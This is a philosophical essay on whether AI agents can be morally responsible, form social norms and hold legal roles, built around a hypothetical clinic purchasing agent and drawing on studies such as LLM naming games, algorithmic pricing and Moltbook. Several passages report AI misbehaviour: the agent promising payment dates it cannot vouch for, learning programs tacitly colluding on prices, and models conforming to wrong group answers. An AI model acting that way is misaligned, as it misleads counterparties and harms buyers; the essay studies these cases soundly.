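In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) reports two arguments that blaming a machine makes no sense. Kenneth Himma holds that it is conceptually impossible to reward or punish something that isn't conscious. Rob Sparrow thinks we can't punish machines because they have no conscious emotions. If blame is meant to make a wrongdoer feel remorse, or suffer as she deserves, then blaming an agent that feels nothing would be pointless.

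But sanctions can also work by making an agent's goals harder to reach. If suppliers stop taking the agent's word, they may insist on payment in advance, which is a worse deal for the clinic. An agent that is trying to get good terms and can foresee this has a reason to keep its promises, even if it wouldn't mind breaking them. So deterrence seems to require goals and foresight, but not feelings.

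The clinic could also have a technician reprogram the agent to stop promising dates. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) includes reprogramming among the forward-looking responses to a machine's wrongdoing. This might work better than a complaint, but it is a clear case of the objective attitude, because it gives the agent no chance to reply. When the supplier complains, the agent can reply that she has misread the email, and she may have.

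Blame also requires a target that remembers what it did. If the manager wiped the agent's stored memory after the broken promise, suppliers could still distrust the agent, but it wouldn't know why. She couldn't make a bookkeeper forget what he had said, even if she sacked him. As long as an owner can erase an agent's memory, she can end its answerability whenever it becomes awkward.

### The responsibility gap

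An agent might promise a payment that it can't vouch for, without being told to, because it has learned from its own dealings that suppliers send the next order sooner if they expect money on Friday. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can't hold the makers and operators of a learning machine morally responsible for what it does, because they can't, in principle, predict it. If the machine can't be responsible either, there is a "responsibility gap". An agent with autonomous knowledge seems especially likely to create one, because it may act on a discovery that no person has made.

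One reply is that the designers, owners, investors and others involved should share the responsibility. Behdadi and Munthe describe Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that someone should agree to accept responsibility for the machine. They note that the gap would seem to remain whenever nobody had agreed, unless a state or regulator assigned the responsibility, which raises questions of legal liability. They add that, if blame depends on desert, nobody can relieve a wrongdoer of it by volunteering. If the agent deserved blame for misleading the supplier, it would still deserve it after the manager accepted responsibility.

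Fenoglio would deny that there is a gap, because people chose the agent's objective, permissions and limits, and if these failed to contain it, that was a failure of human design. This resolves much of the problem. The manager can be at fault for letting a system that learns from results make promises unchecked, even if she didn't foresee this particular falsehood. But carelessness isn't lying, and the manager might have taken every reasonable precaution. In that case, the supplier has still been misled as she would have been by a liar, but no person has lied to her.

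Floridi and Sanders, who separate morality from responsibility, accept this outcome. They think that once we recognise the machine as the source of the evil, we can stop searching for a guilty individual. Their proposal describes the case well, though it leaves the supplier with nobody to blame. Other philosophers would hold the machine responsible because doing so is socially useful, regardless of what the machine deserves. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether we should then hold infants responsible too if that were useful. Most people would refuse, which suggests that they care about more than the benefits of blame.

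### Moral agency without consciousness

The gap would also close if the agent itself could be responsible. Gudmunsen argues that a moral agent must be able to respond adequately to moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, but needn't be conscious. The argument depends on our having good evidence that other people are conscious, because they are so much like us, but no comparable evidence about most non-humans.

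Gudmunsen argues that our concept of a moral agent can't depend on consciousness when we apply it to beings whose consciousness we can't detect. The argument uses an analogy with an imagined planet where half the watery stuff is H2O, half is a different substance, and nobody can ever tell them apart. The inhabitants' word for water would have to cover both.

The comparison isn't exact, because those inhabitants have never identified H2O, whereas we recognise consciousness in one another. We might have formed the concept of a moral agent from human cases, with consciousness as part of it, and be unsure how it applies to anything else. Gudmunsen answers that such a concept would favour humans without good reason. But a condition that is hard to check need not be arbitrary. Even if a jury can't tell whether a man meant to kill, his intent still matters to whether he committed murder.

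Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that an agent could meet each requirement of moral agency without felt experience: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding why things are wrong. You can understand why it matters morally that someone is a refugee, for example, without having been one. Carissa Véliz has objected that an agent needs at least some experience of pleasure and pain to understand such things. Semler replies that people who hold this view have to explain why knowing that pain is bad wouldn't be enough, but admits that the argument is partly speculative, because no known being has moral understanding without consciousness.

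Semler also accepts that supporters of emotion-centred theories of responsibility, such as Strawson's, will resist this conclusion. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, thinks that most defenders of responsibility without consciousness rely on roughly the same argument, and that this argument is insufficient as it stands.

Even if consciousness isn't necessary, the purchasing agent may not qualify. Gudmunsen thinks that no existing machine both responds adequately to moral reasons and is autonomous. A machine that applied a database of people's moral decisions to new cases could respond to moral reasons just as people do, but it would always defer to those people. Gudmunsen adds that an agent isn't autonomous if another agent is the causal source of its actions, as the designer of a system often is. The most promising way to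 make an artificial moral agent would therefore be to let one evolve.

Critics of such arguments point out that parents also give a child its genes and early instruction. But a company that adjusts a model until it gives the answers the company wants has far more control over the model than any parent has over a child.

On Gudmunsen's view, the purchasing agent might be autonomous about gloves but not about lying. It learned from its own dealings that the supplier is slow, but its view that lying is wrong came from human writing and its makers' training. So an agent can have much knowledge of its own and still lack the kind that responsibility requires. It might acquire some of that kind from the supplier. If she wrote that the false promise had led her to borrow money to pay her driver, the agent could conclude for itself that it shouldn't name a date until it had checked. That would be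 a small piece of moral knowledge that nobody had given it, though it would still rely on its training to see why her trouble mattered.

### Which practices should machines join?

Behdadi and Munthe think philosophers should ask how far machines should take part in practices where we normally expect people to be responsible, instead of asking whether machines are moral agents. They find that people in this debate use "moral agent" in so many ways that many of them aren't really disagreeing, and that the debate gives little help to anyone who has to decide what to do with a machine.

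This suits the purchasing agent well, because it can take part in some practices and not others. There might be good reason to let it answer questions about its orders, since nobody else can, but less reason to let it promise payments, unless someone at the clinic has to confirm them. It could help handle a complaint without making the final decision. As it built up a track record, the clinic could trust it with more, much as parents do with a growing child. Behdadi and Munthe suggest this comparison for very advanced machines.

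They admit that their approach faces what they call a demarcation problem. Any test strict enough to keep machines out of a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it, and loosening it to include all of them may let in machines that don't. For instance, a rule that only those who feel remorse may make promises would exclude some people.

Part of the old question remains, because to decide whether the agent should handle complaints, the clinic has to know whether the agent can tell a fair complaint from an unfair one. Behdadi and Munthe can accept this, since they would still use facts about a machine's abilities as evidence. Their proposal does less to help a supplier who wants to know whether she is right to resent the agent, because she isn't asking what policy would be best.

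### Duties without rights

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, question the common assumption that any moral agent is also owed moral concern. They suggest that something is owed concern for its own sake only if it can consciously register that its interests are going well or badly. Someone who never felt pleasure or pain could still do this if she was aware of her aims and of their failure. Others have duties to a newborn baby, who has no duties to them. If limited moral agency is possible without consciousness, a machine could be in the opposite position, with duties to others although nobody had any duties to it.

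They offer this only as a possibility to explore. They deny that current systems have even basic agency, partly because these systems pursue objectives that others have set and don't adapt to new circumstances. The purchasing agent's objectives do come from the clinic, but it adapts to its suppliers every week, so at least the second reason doesn't apply to it.

Floridi and Sanders called the idea of a moral agent that is owed nothing "utterly unrealistic", arguing that such an agent would have to be something that nothing could affect. But a supplier can affect the purchasing agent by lying to it, and if the agent has no interests that count for their own sake, her lie wrongs the clinic and not the agent.

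Darwall's account raises a harder problem, because he thinks that when we demand something of someone, we treat her as an equal who could make demands of us in return. If the supplier holds the agent to its word, it seems she should at least let it explain itself before she condemns it. Formosa and colleagues could say that she owes this to the clinic, or to the truth, and not to the agent. But a participant who must answer every complaint and can never make one is more like a servant than a member. If the agent can complain only on the clinic's behalf, Darwall would have reason to doubt that anyone is really holding it accountable.

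## Can artificial agents take part in making norms and institutions?

People in a society are subject to its norms, and they also maintain and sometimes change those norms by how they treat one another. Suppose several clinics buy through agents like ours, and their suppliers begin to sell through agents too. After a few months, whenever a selling agent writes "noted" under an enquiry, both sides act as though the price will hold until the next day. If a selling agent raises its price sooner, the buying agents take their next few orders elsewhere. Nobody at the clinics or the suppliers planned this or has noticed it. Have the agents made a norm?

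### What makes paper into money

John Searle, who denied that a computer's states mean anything in themselves, set out the best-known theory of institutions in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). His formula is "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of paper printed by the authorized press (X) counts as a five-dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C). A log can serve as a bench because of its size and shape, but the paper works as money only because people collectively accept it as money. Searle calls a role that depends on this kind of acceptance a status function.

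Status functions bring rights and duties, which Searle calls deontic powers. Miller (2005), in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, gives two examples: the bearer of a five-dollar bill has a right to five dollars' worth of goods, and a police officer has a right to arrest people under certain conditions. On Searle's view, there would no longer be any police officers if everyone stopped paying attention to them.

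This acceptance depends on collective intentionality, the capacity to intend or believe something as "we". A violinist in an orchestra, for instance, intends to play her part in *our* performance. Searle thinks such an intention doesn't reduce to what each player intends and believes separately.

His theory leaves three places that a machine might fill:

- **A thing with a status**, like the banknote.
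- **A holder of powers and duties**, like the police officer.
- **One of those whose acceptance keeps the institution going**, like the people who use the money and obey the officer.

Almost anything can fill the first place. A message from the purchasing agent counts as an order if the clinic and its suppliers agree that it does.

The second place is harder for an agent to fill. The clinic could declare that the agent counts as its authorised buyer for anything under £500. But Searle thinks rights and duties work by giving us reasons to act that don't depend on what we want. A banknote can't respond to reasons, so the right to the goods belongs to whoever holds the note. If the agent can't respond to reasons either, the power to buy belongs to the clinic. Someone who thinks language agents have beliefs and desires could say the agent treats the £500 limit as a reason to stop. Giving the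 agent the second place would then mean revising Searle's view of machines, but not his view of institutions.

On Searle's theory, machines cannot take part at all in the collective acceptance that sustains institutions, because acceptance is a state of mind. He excludes animals for a different reason. *Evolutionarily Primitive Social Entities* (2026) explains that he credits many social animals with collective intentionality but denies that they can assign status functions, because doing so requires language. *The Participation Game* (2023) quotes his slogan "no language, no deontology". Language models have the language that animals lack, but Searle would say they have no intentions to express in it.

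*Evolutionarily Primitive Social Entities* argues that Searle's account of collective intentionality requires too much thinking to explain the social lives of creatures without language. If we relaxed that requirement for wolves that hunt together, we would need a new reason to keep it strict for machines. Consciousness might be one, since wolves presumably have it. *The Participation Game* predicts that AI systems with enough cultural understanding will one day join people in making and maintaining social categories.

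### Walking together

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert explains social facts in terms of commitments. Her best-known example is two people out for a walk together. If one draws ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain, as she wouldn't be if a stranger walking beside her did the same. Gilbert says this is because the two have a joint commitment. Each has openly expressed readiness to walk with the other, and both know this. Neither can now cancel the commitment alone, and each owes it to the other to do her part. Gilbert explains conventions and group beliefs in a similar way.

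In her theory, people can also give a machine a status by jointly committing to treat it in a certain way. But the theory links the second and third places. The duties that come from a joint commitment belong to the parties who made it, so the purchasing agent could owe them only if it were one of those parties.

The agent can write "Agreed", but it is unclear whether the word expresses any readiness to commit. The agent also seems to lack the control over its own future that a commitment involves, since the manager could delete the agreement from the agent's store overnight. To admit the agent as a party, we would have to count as readiness a stable disposition to do its part and to accept complaints when it doesn't. That would be a large change to Gilbert's account, because her parties bind their own wills, and something without a will can have a disposition.

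Neither theory recognises the agents' use of "noted" as an institution. Nobody has accepted it as "we", and nobody has openly committed to it.

### Acceptance or use?

Miller doubts that acceptance is anything more than use. People might trade with rare shells that nobody wants for their own sake. Each person takes shells in return for goods, intends to keep doing so, and believes that the others do and intend the same. The shells are then a medium of exchange, although nobody has a right to have a shell accepted. In Miller's view, people who exchange goods for dollars have accepted dollars in the only sense that matters.

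Someone can also have the rights that come with a role without being able to perform its function. Miller imagines a man who is fully accredited as a surgeon but can't operate and leaves the work to colleagues. He has a surgeon's rights, but Miller denies that he is a surgeon. Similarly, declaring the purchasing agent to be the clinic's buyer wouldn't make it one if it couldn't tell prices from other numbers.

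Miller's argument brings machines closer to the third place. If agents accepted vouchers as payment because they expected to spend them elsewhere, they would be doing what the shell traders do. But Miller's traders have intentions and beliefs, so the agents would qualify only if they had them too.

The argument also works better for money than for duties. Someone who refuses a shell as payment breaks no rule, so even if "noted" works among the agents, a seller who raises its price early hasn't necessarily wronged anyone. Miller adds that some rights don't depend on acceptance, such as a listener's right to have speakers aim at the truth. If he is right, the purchasing agent would be wrong to invent a rival offer even in a trade where everyone put up with such lies.

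Searle can answer part of this. He pointed out that a banknote that fell from the press into a crack in the floor would still be money, even if nobody ever thought about it, because people accept the general rule about notes from that press. Similarly, people can accept the rules of an online marketplace and leave agents to apply them millions of times. This reasoning probably covers most of what commercial agents do today. It doesn't cover "noted", because no person has accepted any rule about it.

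### Norms that engineers supply

Computer scientists were studying norms among artificial agents long before language models existed, but the designers usually supplied the norms. *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions* (2021), for example, bases institutions for software agents on Searle's status functions and links each status function to the purposes it serves.

Jones, Artikis and Pitt, in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, point out that a socio-technical system needs normative power as well as obligations and permissions. Normative power is the ability to change other people's normative position, for instance by marrying two people, validating a will or altering a regulation. They criticise a model that gives a power to any agent with a label such as "professor" for not explaining what it is to exercise that power. They accept that programmers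 have to simplify social concepts, but think programmers should first work out what they are simplifying.

Some researchers in this tradition worry about the language-model systems that have followed it. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, report a concern that many of these systems borrow the field's vocabulary but lack genuine autonomy and sophisticated social interaction. Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, argue that fluent language doesn't make something a social agent. They want developers to give each agent a detailed role, supported by explicit norms, commitments and memory.

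That may well produce better agents, but it can't show whether agents make norms of their own, because the developers have put the norms in. Anagnou and Salge (2026) make this objection to much of the field in *In Search of Machine Normativity*. Earlier researchers simulated the emergence of norms, but they typically counted a norm as having emerged once a fixed share of the agents had adopted a behaviour. The share ranged from 35% to 100% across studies, and the designers had also chosen how the behaviour would spread.

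### A definition that leaves out minds

Anagnou and Salge take their approach from research on animals. If we look only for human abilities, such as shared intentions, we will miss any norms that arise in another way. They therefore define a norm by what happens in a group:

1. There is a regularity in the behaviour of a community.
2. The members maintain it socially. For this, they must be able to affect one another, each must act as if it has something at stake, and they must be able to affect that stake through reward or punishment.
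3. The regularity is one of several possible equilibria, or stable outcomes. Other communities in similar conditions could settle on a different one.

If all the animals in a dry region drink at the same pool, their shared behavior is a regularity but not a norm, because the landscape explains it. Anagnou and Salge call this environmental scaffolding. Weber's pedestrians, who all put up umbrellas when it rains, are a human example.

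The definition gives researchers three tests, which they can run on people, animals or machines:

1. **Regularity.** Measure the behaviour across the population. If it doesn't become more uniform, there is nothing to explain.
2. **Social maintenance.** Take away the members' means of rewarding and punishing one another. If the regularity disappears, they were maintaining it. If it survives, find out whether the same community used to maintain it, since people often keep to a norm after others have stopped enforcing it.
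3. **Multiple equilibria.** Run the system many times from similar starting points. If it always ends in the same place, the way the members interact has forced the outcome, which Anagnou and Salge call social scaffolding. If it ends in different places, the regularity is a norm.

We could test the use of "noted" by replaying the market from its logs while hiding from the buying agents which sellers had raised their prices early. If sellers then stopped holding their prices, the practice would pass the second test. It would pass the third if some replays settled on two days, or on no fixed period.

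The third test may be too strict. Every lasting society restricts killing among its members, and one that didn't would soon collapse. If similar societies always end up with such a restriction, it seems to count as social scaffolding, though it is as clear a norm as any. Anagnou and Salge could reply that societies differ widely over which killings they forbid. That would explain why the detailed rules count as norms, but not why the shared restriction does. It seems better to treat variation between groups as good evidence of a norm than as part of what a norm is.

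### A race for speed and a war over prices

Anagnou and Salge explain the third test with two examples from markets. Some trading firms make money by reacting to price changes before their rivals. Between Chicago and New York, a dedicated fibre-optic cable cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon made the cable obsolete by cutting the time to 8.5. No firm would have paid for these links without competitors, so the pressure is social. But no firm can punish another for being fast, and if they all held back, the first to speed up would undo the arrangement. Firms in every market with this design therefore race towards the limit of current technology, and because the race has only one outcome, it is social scaffolding.

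Pricing algorithms behave differently. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, created a simulated market in which two firms repeatedly set prices, each through its own learning program. A program keeps a table with a value for every price it could charge in every situation, where a situation consists of the prices that the firms charged recently. After each round, it changes one entry in the table:

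*new value* = (1 − α) × *old value* + α × (*profit this round* + δ × *best value in the next situation*)

Here α is the speed of learning, and δ is the weight the program gives to future profits. Most of the time, the program charges the price with the highest value, but it sometimes picks one at random to find out what happens.

The programs usually needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. By then they were charging much more than competing firms would, though somewhat less than a monopoly. If one program cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and prices then gradually rose again. The programs had no instructions to collude and didn't communicate. They colluded less when there were more firms, but still colluded substantially with three or four. Anagnou and Salge note that across 1,000 runs with identical settings, prices settled at different levels depending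 on each run's history. The high prices therefore count as a norm.

This conclusion depends on the punishments, because economists call high prices collusion only if firms keep them up by rewarding and punishing one another. That requirement is close to Anagnou and Salge's second test. Two computer scientists, Waltman and Kaymak, had earlier found that learning programs with no memory of past actions kept prices even further above the competitive level. Such programs can't punish a rival, so Calvano and colleagues suspect that they had just failed to learn the best strategy.

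The pricing programs are a difficult case for the bridging premise that whatever acts towards others from knowledge of its own is a social actor. They meet this condition but seem no more to take part in social life than the chess program that had studied one opponent's habits. Each program learned its table of prices from its own dealings and can revise it, and a program from another run would have a different table, so by our working definition each has knowledge of its own. Each acts towards others when it uses this knowledge to punish a rival.

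### Agreeing on a name

The best-known experiment on conventions among language models is a naming game. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with populations of 24 agents, all copies of the same model. It worked as follows:

1. The software picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from a list of ten letters.
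2. If the names matched, both agents gained 100 points. If not, both lost 50.
3. Each agent had a record of its own last five games, including what it and its partner had chosen.
4. The software then picked another pair.

Every population settled on a single name, although the instructions didn't mention a population and no agent gained anything from wider agreement. With three of the four models, this happened within about 15 rounds, with each agent playing about two games per round on average. Populations of 200 agents and populations choosing from 26 letters also reached agreement.

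Some names won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference between them. The researchers traced this bias in one model, using only the letters Q and M. With no record of past games, agents chose M 50.8% of the time. After two failed games in which an agent had played M and then Q, it chose M next 84.8% of the time. When it had played Q and then M, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time, whereas an unbiased agent would have chosen Q 84.8% of the time. Such small differences in how agents read their records pushed whole populations towards M.

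The researchers then tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other name. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough. With language models, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the population already used. Populations of agents running one of the models abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents.

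Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg object that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known result. When they showed a model the instructions, its response identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful move as the best strategy. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that this strategy would prevent general agreement, because different pairs would get stuck on different names. They also point out that a model following a memorised script wouldn't give way to a committed minority.

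This is a good defence of the claim that the agreement emerged from the agents' interactions. But the reply also reports that every model tested thought it was playing against a single partner, so the agents kept up a convention across a community that none of them knew existed. On Gilbert's theory, that rules out a joint commitment, because the parties must know about the commitment.

### Norms, emulations and scaffolding

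Anagnou and Salge apply their tests to two experiments. In the first, Zhu and colleagues adapted Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which people often agreed with a group that was plainly wrong. They chose questions that a language model answered correctly on its own, then showed it a dialogue in which several other participants gave the same wrong answer. The model switched to that answer in many cases.

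Anagnou and Salge judge that the model's agreement with the group isn't a norm, because the other participants were only lines of text and couldn't respond to the model or affect anything it cared about. People once maintained a norm of agreeing with the group, and the model learned the behaviour from their writing. Anagnou and Salge call it an emulated regularity with an emulated stake behind it, meaning that the model acts as if agreement mattered to it. A later study by Bito and colleagues supports this, finding that five of the six models tested conformed more when social pressure was greater, for example when their vote was public or they would have to keep working with the others.

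The second experiment, the naming game, passes all three tests. Anagnou and Salge accept that its conventions are norms, though they call the evidence for multiple equilibria weak because some names win so often. They also note that the experimenters gave the agents a stake by telling them to collect points. The game therefore shows that language models can sustain a norm, but not which norms they would form on their own.

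In one experiment, copies of the same model played a donor game in which they chose how much to give one another, and the best scorers passed on advice to the next generation. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among copies of GPT-4o. But the experimenters had set the agents' goal in both cases, telling them to maximise what they ended up with.

Working agents often have no such score. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a firm's purchasing agent. The firm tells it to bargain well, but it also tries to help the seller's agent. Its training largely determines how it weighs these two aims, so we can't predict from a table of payoffs what norms many such agents would form. Training can also give agents preferences that nobody chose. In one study, language models chose between products based on their descriptions, and they favored descriptions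 written by a language model more often than people did. If purchasing agents share this preference, suppliers will learn to have language models write their catalogues.

A later experiment, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), complicates the conclusion about the naming game. It varied the population size, using simulated agents that chose between two words with probabilities taken from real models. As the population grew, the same word won more often, in one case rising from 63% of runs to 72%, 98% and finally 100%. The population size at which the same word always won ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

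Above that size, the convention fails the third test, so Anagnou and Salge reclassify it as social scaffolding. This is strange, because agents in a very large population match words and gain and lose points just as agents in a small one do. Whether the agents in the large population have a norm would then depend on what had happened in other runs, not on anything they did. That is another reason not to make multiple equilibria part of the definition.

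### Telling a rule from a habit

People who join a group have to work out which of its habits are compulsory. A new buyer might notice that everyone in the trade quotes prices without tax and that one supplier ends every email with a joke. She will soon realise she needs to copy only the first. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, October 2026) calls this ability normative competence and tests language models for it.

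A small language model joined two established agents to discuss difficult exam questions. The established agents followed a norm that nobody explained to the newcomer, such as saying "brimble" instead of "because". If the newcomer's message followed the norm, they shared their reasoning, which helped it answer the question. Otherwise, they wrote only "No response." The researchers used 48 arbitrary norms so that the newcomer couldn't rely on anything it had learned in training.

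Newcomers that had only a record of the last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the norm, even when a much stronger model wrote their messages. They did better when the researchers added a component designed to work out the norm and edit each message to fit it, though the results varied widely with the model and the kind of norm.

The researchers then gave the established agents personal habits that had no effect on whether they shared their reasoning. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the norm best copied the most habits. The newcomers included the habits in their own descriptions of the norm. Components that tracked which messages had received no response reduced the copying but didn't end it.

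Finally, the researchers made copying interfere with answering. They limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Young children also copy pointless actions, partly because they take them to be norms, but they copy less when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. The language models kept copying and could not fit both the norm and the answer within the limit. With the component that had worked best, their accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half.

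Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate behaviour without inferring whether the group requires it. The experiment supports this for the models they used, but the newcomer was a small model, and more capable ones may do better. It is also hard to tell a rule from a habit when the only punishment is silence. People often find out by asking, which the newcomers couldn't do.

The study shows that an agent's own knowledge matters most when it has to follow unwritten local rules. Nobody can train a model in advance on the unwritten rules of every trade, since they are numerous, local and always changing. The purchasing agent has to learn them from its own dealings, so taking part in a local norm requires autonomous knowledge. The newcomers' failure shows that a record of those dealings isn't enough.

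### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. The agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether the agents have norms.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents during the first month and found signs of norms. In 69% of the 189 communities they examined, at least one group of posts followed a recognisable pattern. Agents also objected to behaviour that didn't fit. On 9 February, agents published more than 356,000 automated posts for creating a kind of digital token, 96% of that day's posts. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing such activity in communities devoted to other topics, and 305 of them were complaints. One agent complained that its feed was "90% JSON blobs", meaning blocks of computer code. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*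 (2026) similarly found that posts giving risky instructions were more likely than others to attract replies that enforced norms. This paper suggests that groups of agents may develop rudimentary normative behaviour through interaction alone.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, and concluded that Moltbook has the form of a social network but not the function. Among their findings:

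- 91.4% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started.
- Only 3.3% of interactions between agents were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.
- 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, and only 1,084 comments received a downvote.

These findings matter for the second test because an objection can help maintain a norm only if it reaches and affects the offender. If authors don't come back to read the replies, and hardly anyone votes against anything, most objections on Moltbook can do neither. Anagnou and Salge warn that language models may talk about a norm, or even apologise for breaking it, without changing what they do. The complaints that Feng and colleagues found might be talk of this kind.

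Feng and colleagues offer weak evidence that agents respond to one another's votes. The more popular agents tended to post more after their most upvoted post than before it, but an agent whose most upvoted post comes early will have more posts after it even if votes don't affect how much it posts.

The regular patterns may arise simply because the agents all follow the same checklist. Every 30 minutes, an agent on Moltbook downloads the checklist from the site and works through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after six changes to the site's instructions. When the site limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell from 33 to 4. General advice such as "upvote good posts" had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist.

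*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) proposes treating gradual convergence among the agents on Moltbook as a sign of socialisation. Convergence alone would satisfy only the first of the three tests.

Moltbook is also a poor guide to what agents like ours would do. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, its agents have no lasting memory between sessions and no real goals there. The purchasing agents deal with the same suppliers for years, remember who broke an arrangement, and can switch suppliers.

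### Norms in a group and norms for its members

An observer who knew nothing about traffic rules could learn to predict that cars will stop at red lights. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that this observer would miss that drivers also treat a red light as a reason to stop, and as a reason to criticise anyone who doesn't.

Hart's distinction lets us say what the pricing programs and the naming agents have and what they lack. Both groups have norms in the sense that their regularities don't depend on our describing them as norms. The high prices, for example, last because each program punishes the other for undercutting it, and they would last even if no economist were watching.

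But there is little evidence that the agents treat them as norms. A pricing program stores a number for each price, but nothing in it represents a price as required. The naming agents are given no information about a community that could require anything. The model is instructed to predict what a player will choose next, which puts it in much the same position as Hart's observer. The agents on Moltbook do use the language of criticism, but nobody has shown that it guides what they do.

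The purchasing agents could provide better evidence. We could check whether they distinguish a seller that raises its price early from one that is just eccentric. We could also check whether a selling agent still honours "noted" with a buyer that it will never meet again and that can't warn others. If it does, its training alone might explain this, as with honesty. But if the agents passed both tests, and also accepted correction when they broke the rule themselves, it would be hard to maintain that the norm existed only in our description. Searle could still deny that they accept anything as "we", but he would have to rely on his view of what goes on inside machines, because the agents' conduct would not support his denial.

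Suppose the owners find out about "noted", decide that it is useful and begin to rely on it themselves, so that a supplier's manager apologises when her agent raises a price too soon. People would then accept that "noted" counts as holding a price, which would make it an institutional fact even by Searle's standards. But the agents would have created the practice that people accepted.

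## What would recognition change in law and political order?

Suppose a supplier's selling agent writes "noted" under the clinic's enquiry and raises its price an hour later, and the clinic sues. A judge could enforce the practice as a custom of the trade without deciding anything about the agents that started it. Partial recognition of this sort is common in law, because someone can have some of the roles of a person in business without the others. These roles include making contracts, acting for someone else, owning property, owing damages and going to court. An adult can normally have all of them, but a child can own a house that she can't sell by herself, and an employee can sign a contract for a company without owing anything under it. We can therefore ask separately whether an artificial agent should have each role.

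### Contracts that nobody has read

In most of the United States, artificial agents already help make contracts. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, such as a shopper who clicks a button knowing it will complete the sale.

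Under Section 14, an order that a machine places while everyone is asleep can create a contract, even though a contract normally needs two parties who intend to make it. According to the official comment on the Act, the intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. On this view, the clinic's manager supplied the intention when she set the purchasing agent to work, even if she never heard about the order.

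The contract is between the clinic and the supplier. The Act's drafters describe an electronic agent as a tool, and under section 9, what a person's tool does counts as the person's own act. So the purchasing agent can form a contract but can't be a party to one, which means that it owes nothing and the supplier can't sue it.

The drafters mostly had in mind software that reorders stock when it runs low. But they thought electronic agents might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", by learning from experience and changing their own instructions. They expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. The purchasing agent comes close to this description. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that today's AI agents can probably make binding transactions for the people who use them.

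The law is less clear when an agent gets an order wrong. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) points to a provision of the Act that lets a user reverse some transactions. But the official comment limits this right to an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100 on a website that gives her no chance to correct it. If the agent makes the mistake, the parties usually have to rely on their contract and the general law of mistake.

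### Ten thousand masks

Suppose the purchasing agent orders 10,000 masks at 2 euros each when the clinic needed only 1,000. It had learned from two winters of orders that this supplier runs short in January, but it badly overestimated how far ahead to buy. The bill is 20,000 euros, of which 18,000 is for masks the clinic didn't need. To keep the comparison simple, suppose also that the clinic pays for the 1,000 it needed, nobody else will buy the other 9,000, and the price only covers the supplier's costs. Somebody then has to bear the 18,000 euro loss.

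If the agent is a tool, the clinic loses all the money, as it would if the manager had typed an extra zero. The clinic might recover some of it from the software company, if their contract allows it. It might also avoid being bound by the order if the supplier knew, or should have known, that the order was a mistake.

That second way out depends on whose knowledge counts. Suppose the supplier sells through an agent that remembers this clinic has never bought more than 1,200 masks at once, though none of the supplier's staff know this. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. The majority asked what the programmer had known, because the programs could only do what he had written them to do, and held that the trades were binding. This test works badly for an agent with knowledge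 of its own, since no programmer had that knowledge. If the law treated the selling agent as the supplier's representative, a court could apply the ordinary rule that a business counts as knowing what its representatives learn in doing their jobs. The clinic might then escape the order, and the supplier would lose the 18,000 euros.

### A status for each risk

Teubner (2018), in *Digital Personhood?*, proposes a status of this kind. His earlier theory explained why people personify things they can't predict. Here he argues that the law should match the status of software to the risk that it creates:

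- When software makes decisions that nobody can predict, it should have limited legal personhood as a representative that makes contracts for someone else.
- When people and software work together so closely that we can't separate their contributions, the law should treat the whole association as the party to the contract.
- When many systems interact and nobody can identify who or what caused a loss, the law should define a "risk pool" that pays for it.

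A representative can bind the clinic only within its authority. If the clinic had told its suppliers that the agent could spend at most 5,000 euros on an order, the supplier couldn't enforce an order for 20,000 euros and would bear the loss. If the clinic had set no limit, the clinic would bear the loss, as it would if the agent were a tool.

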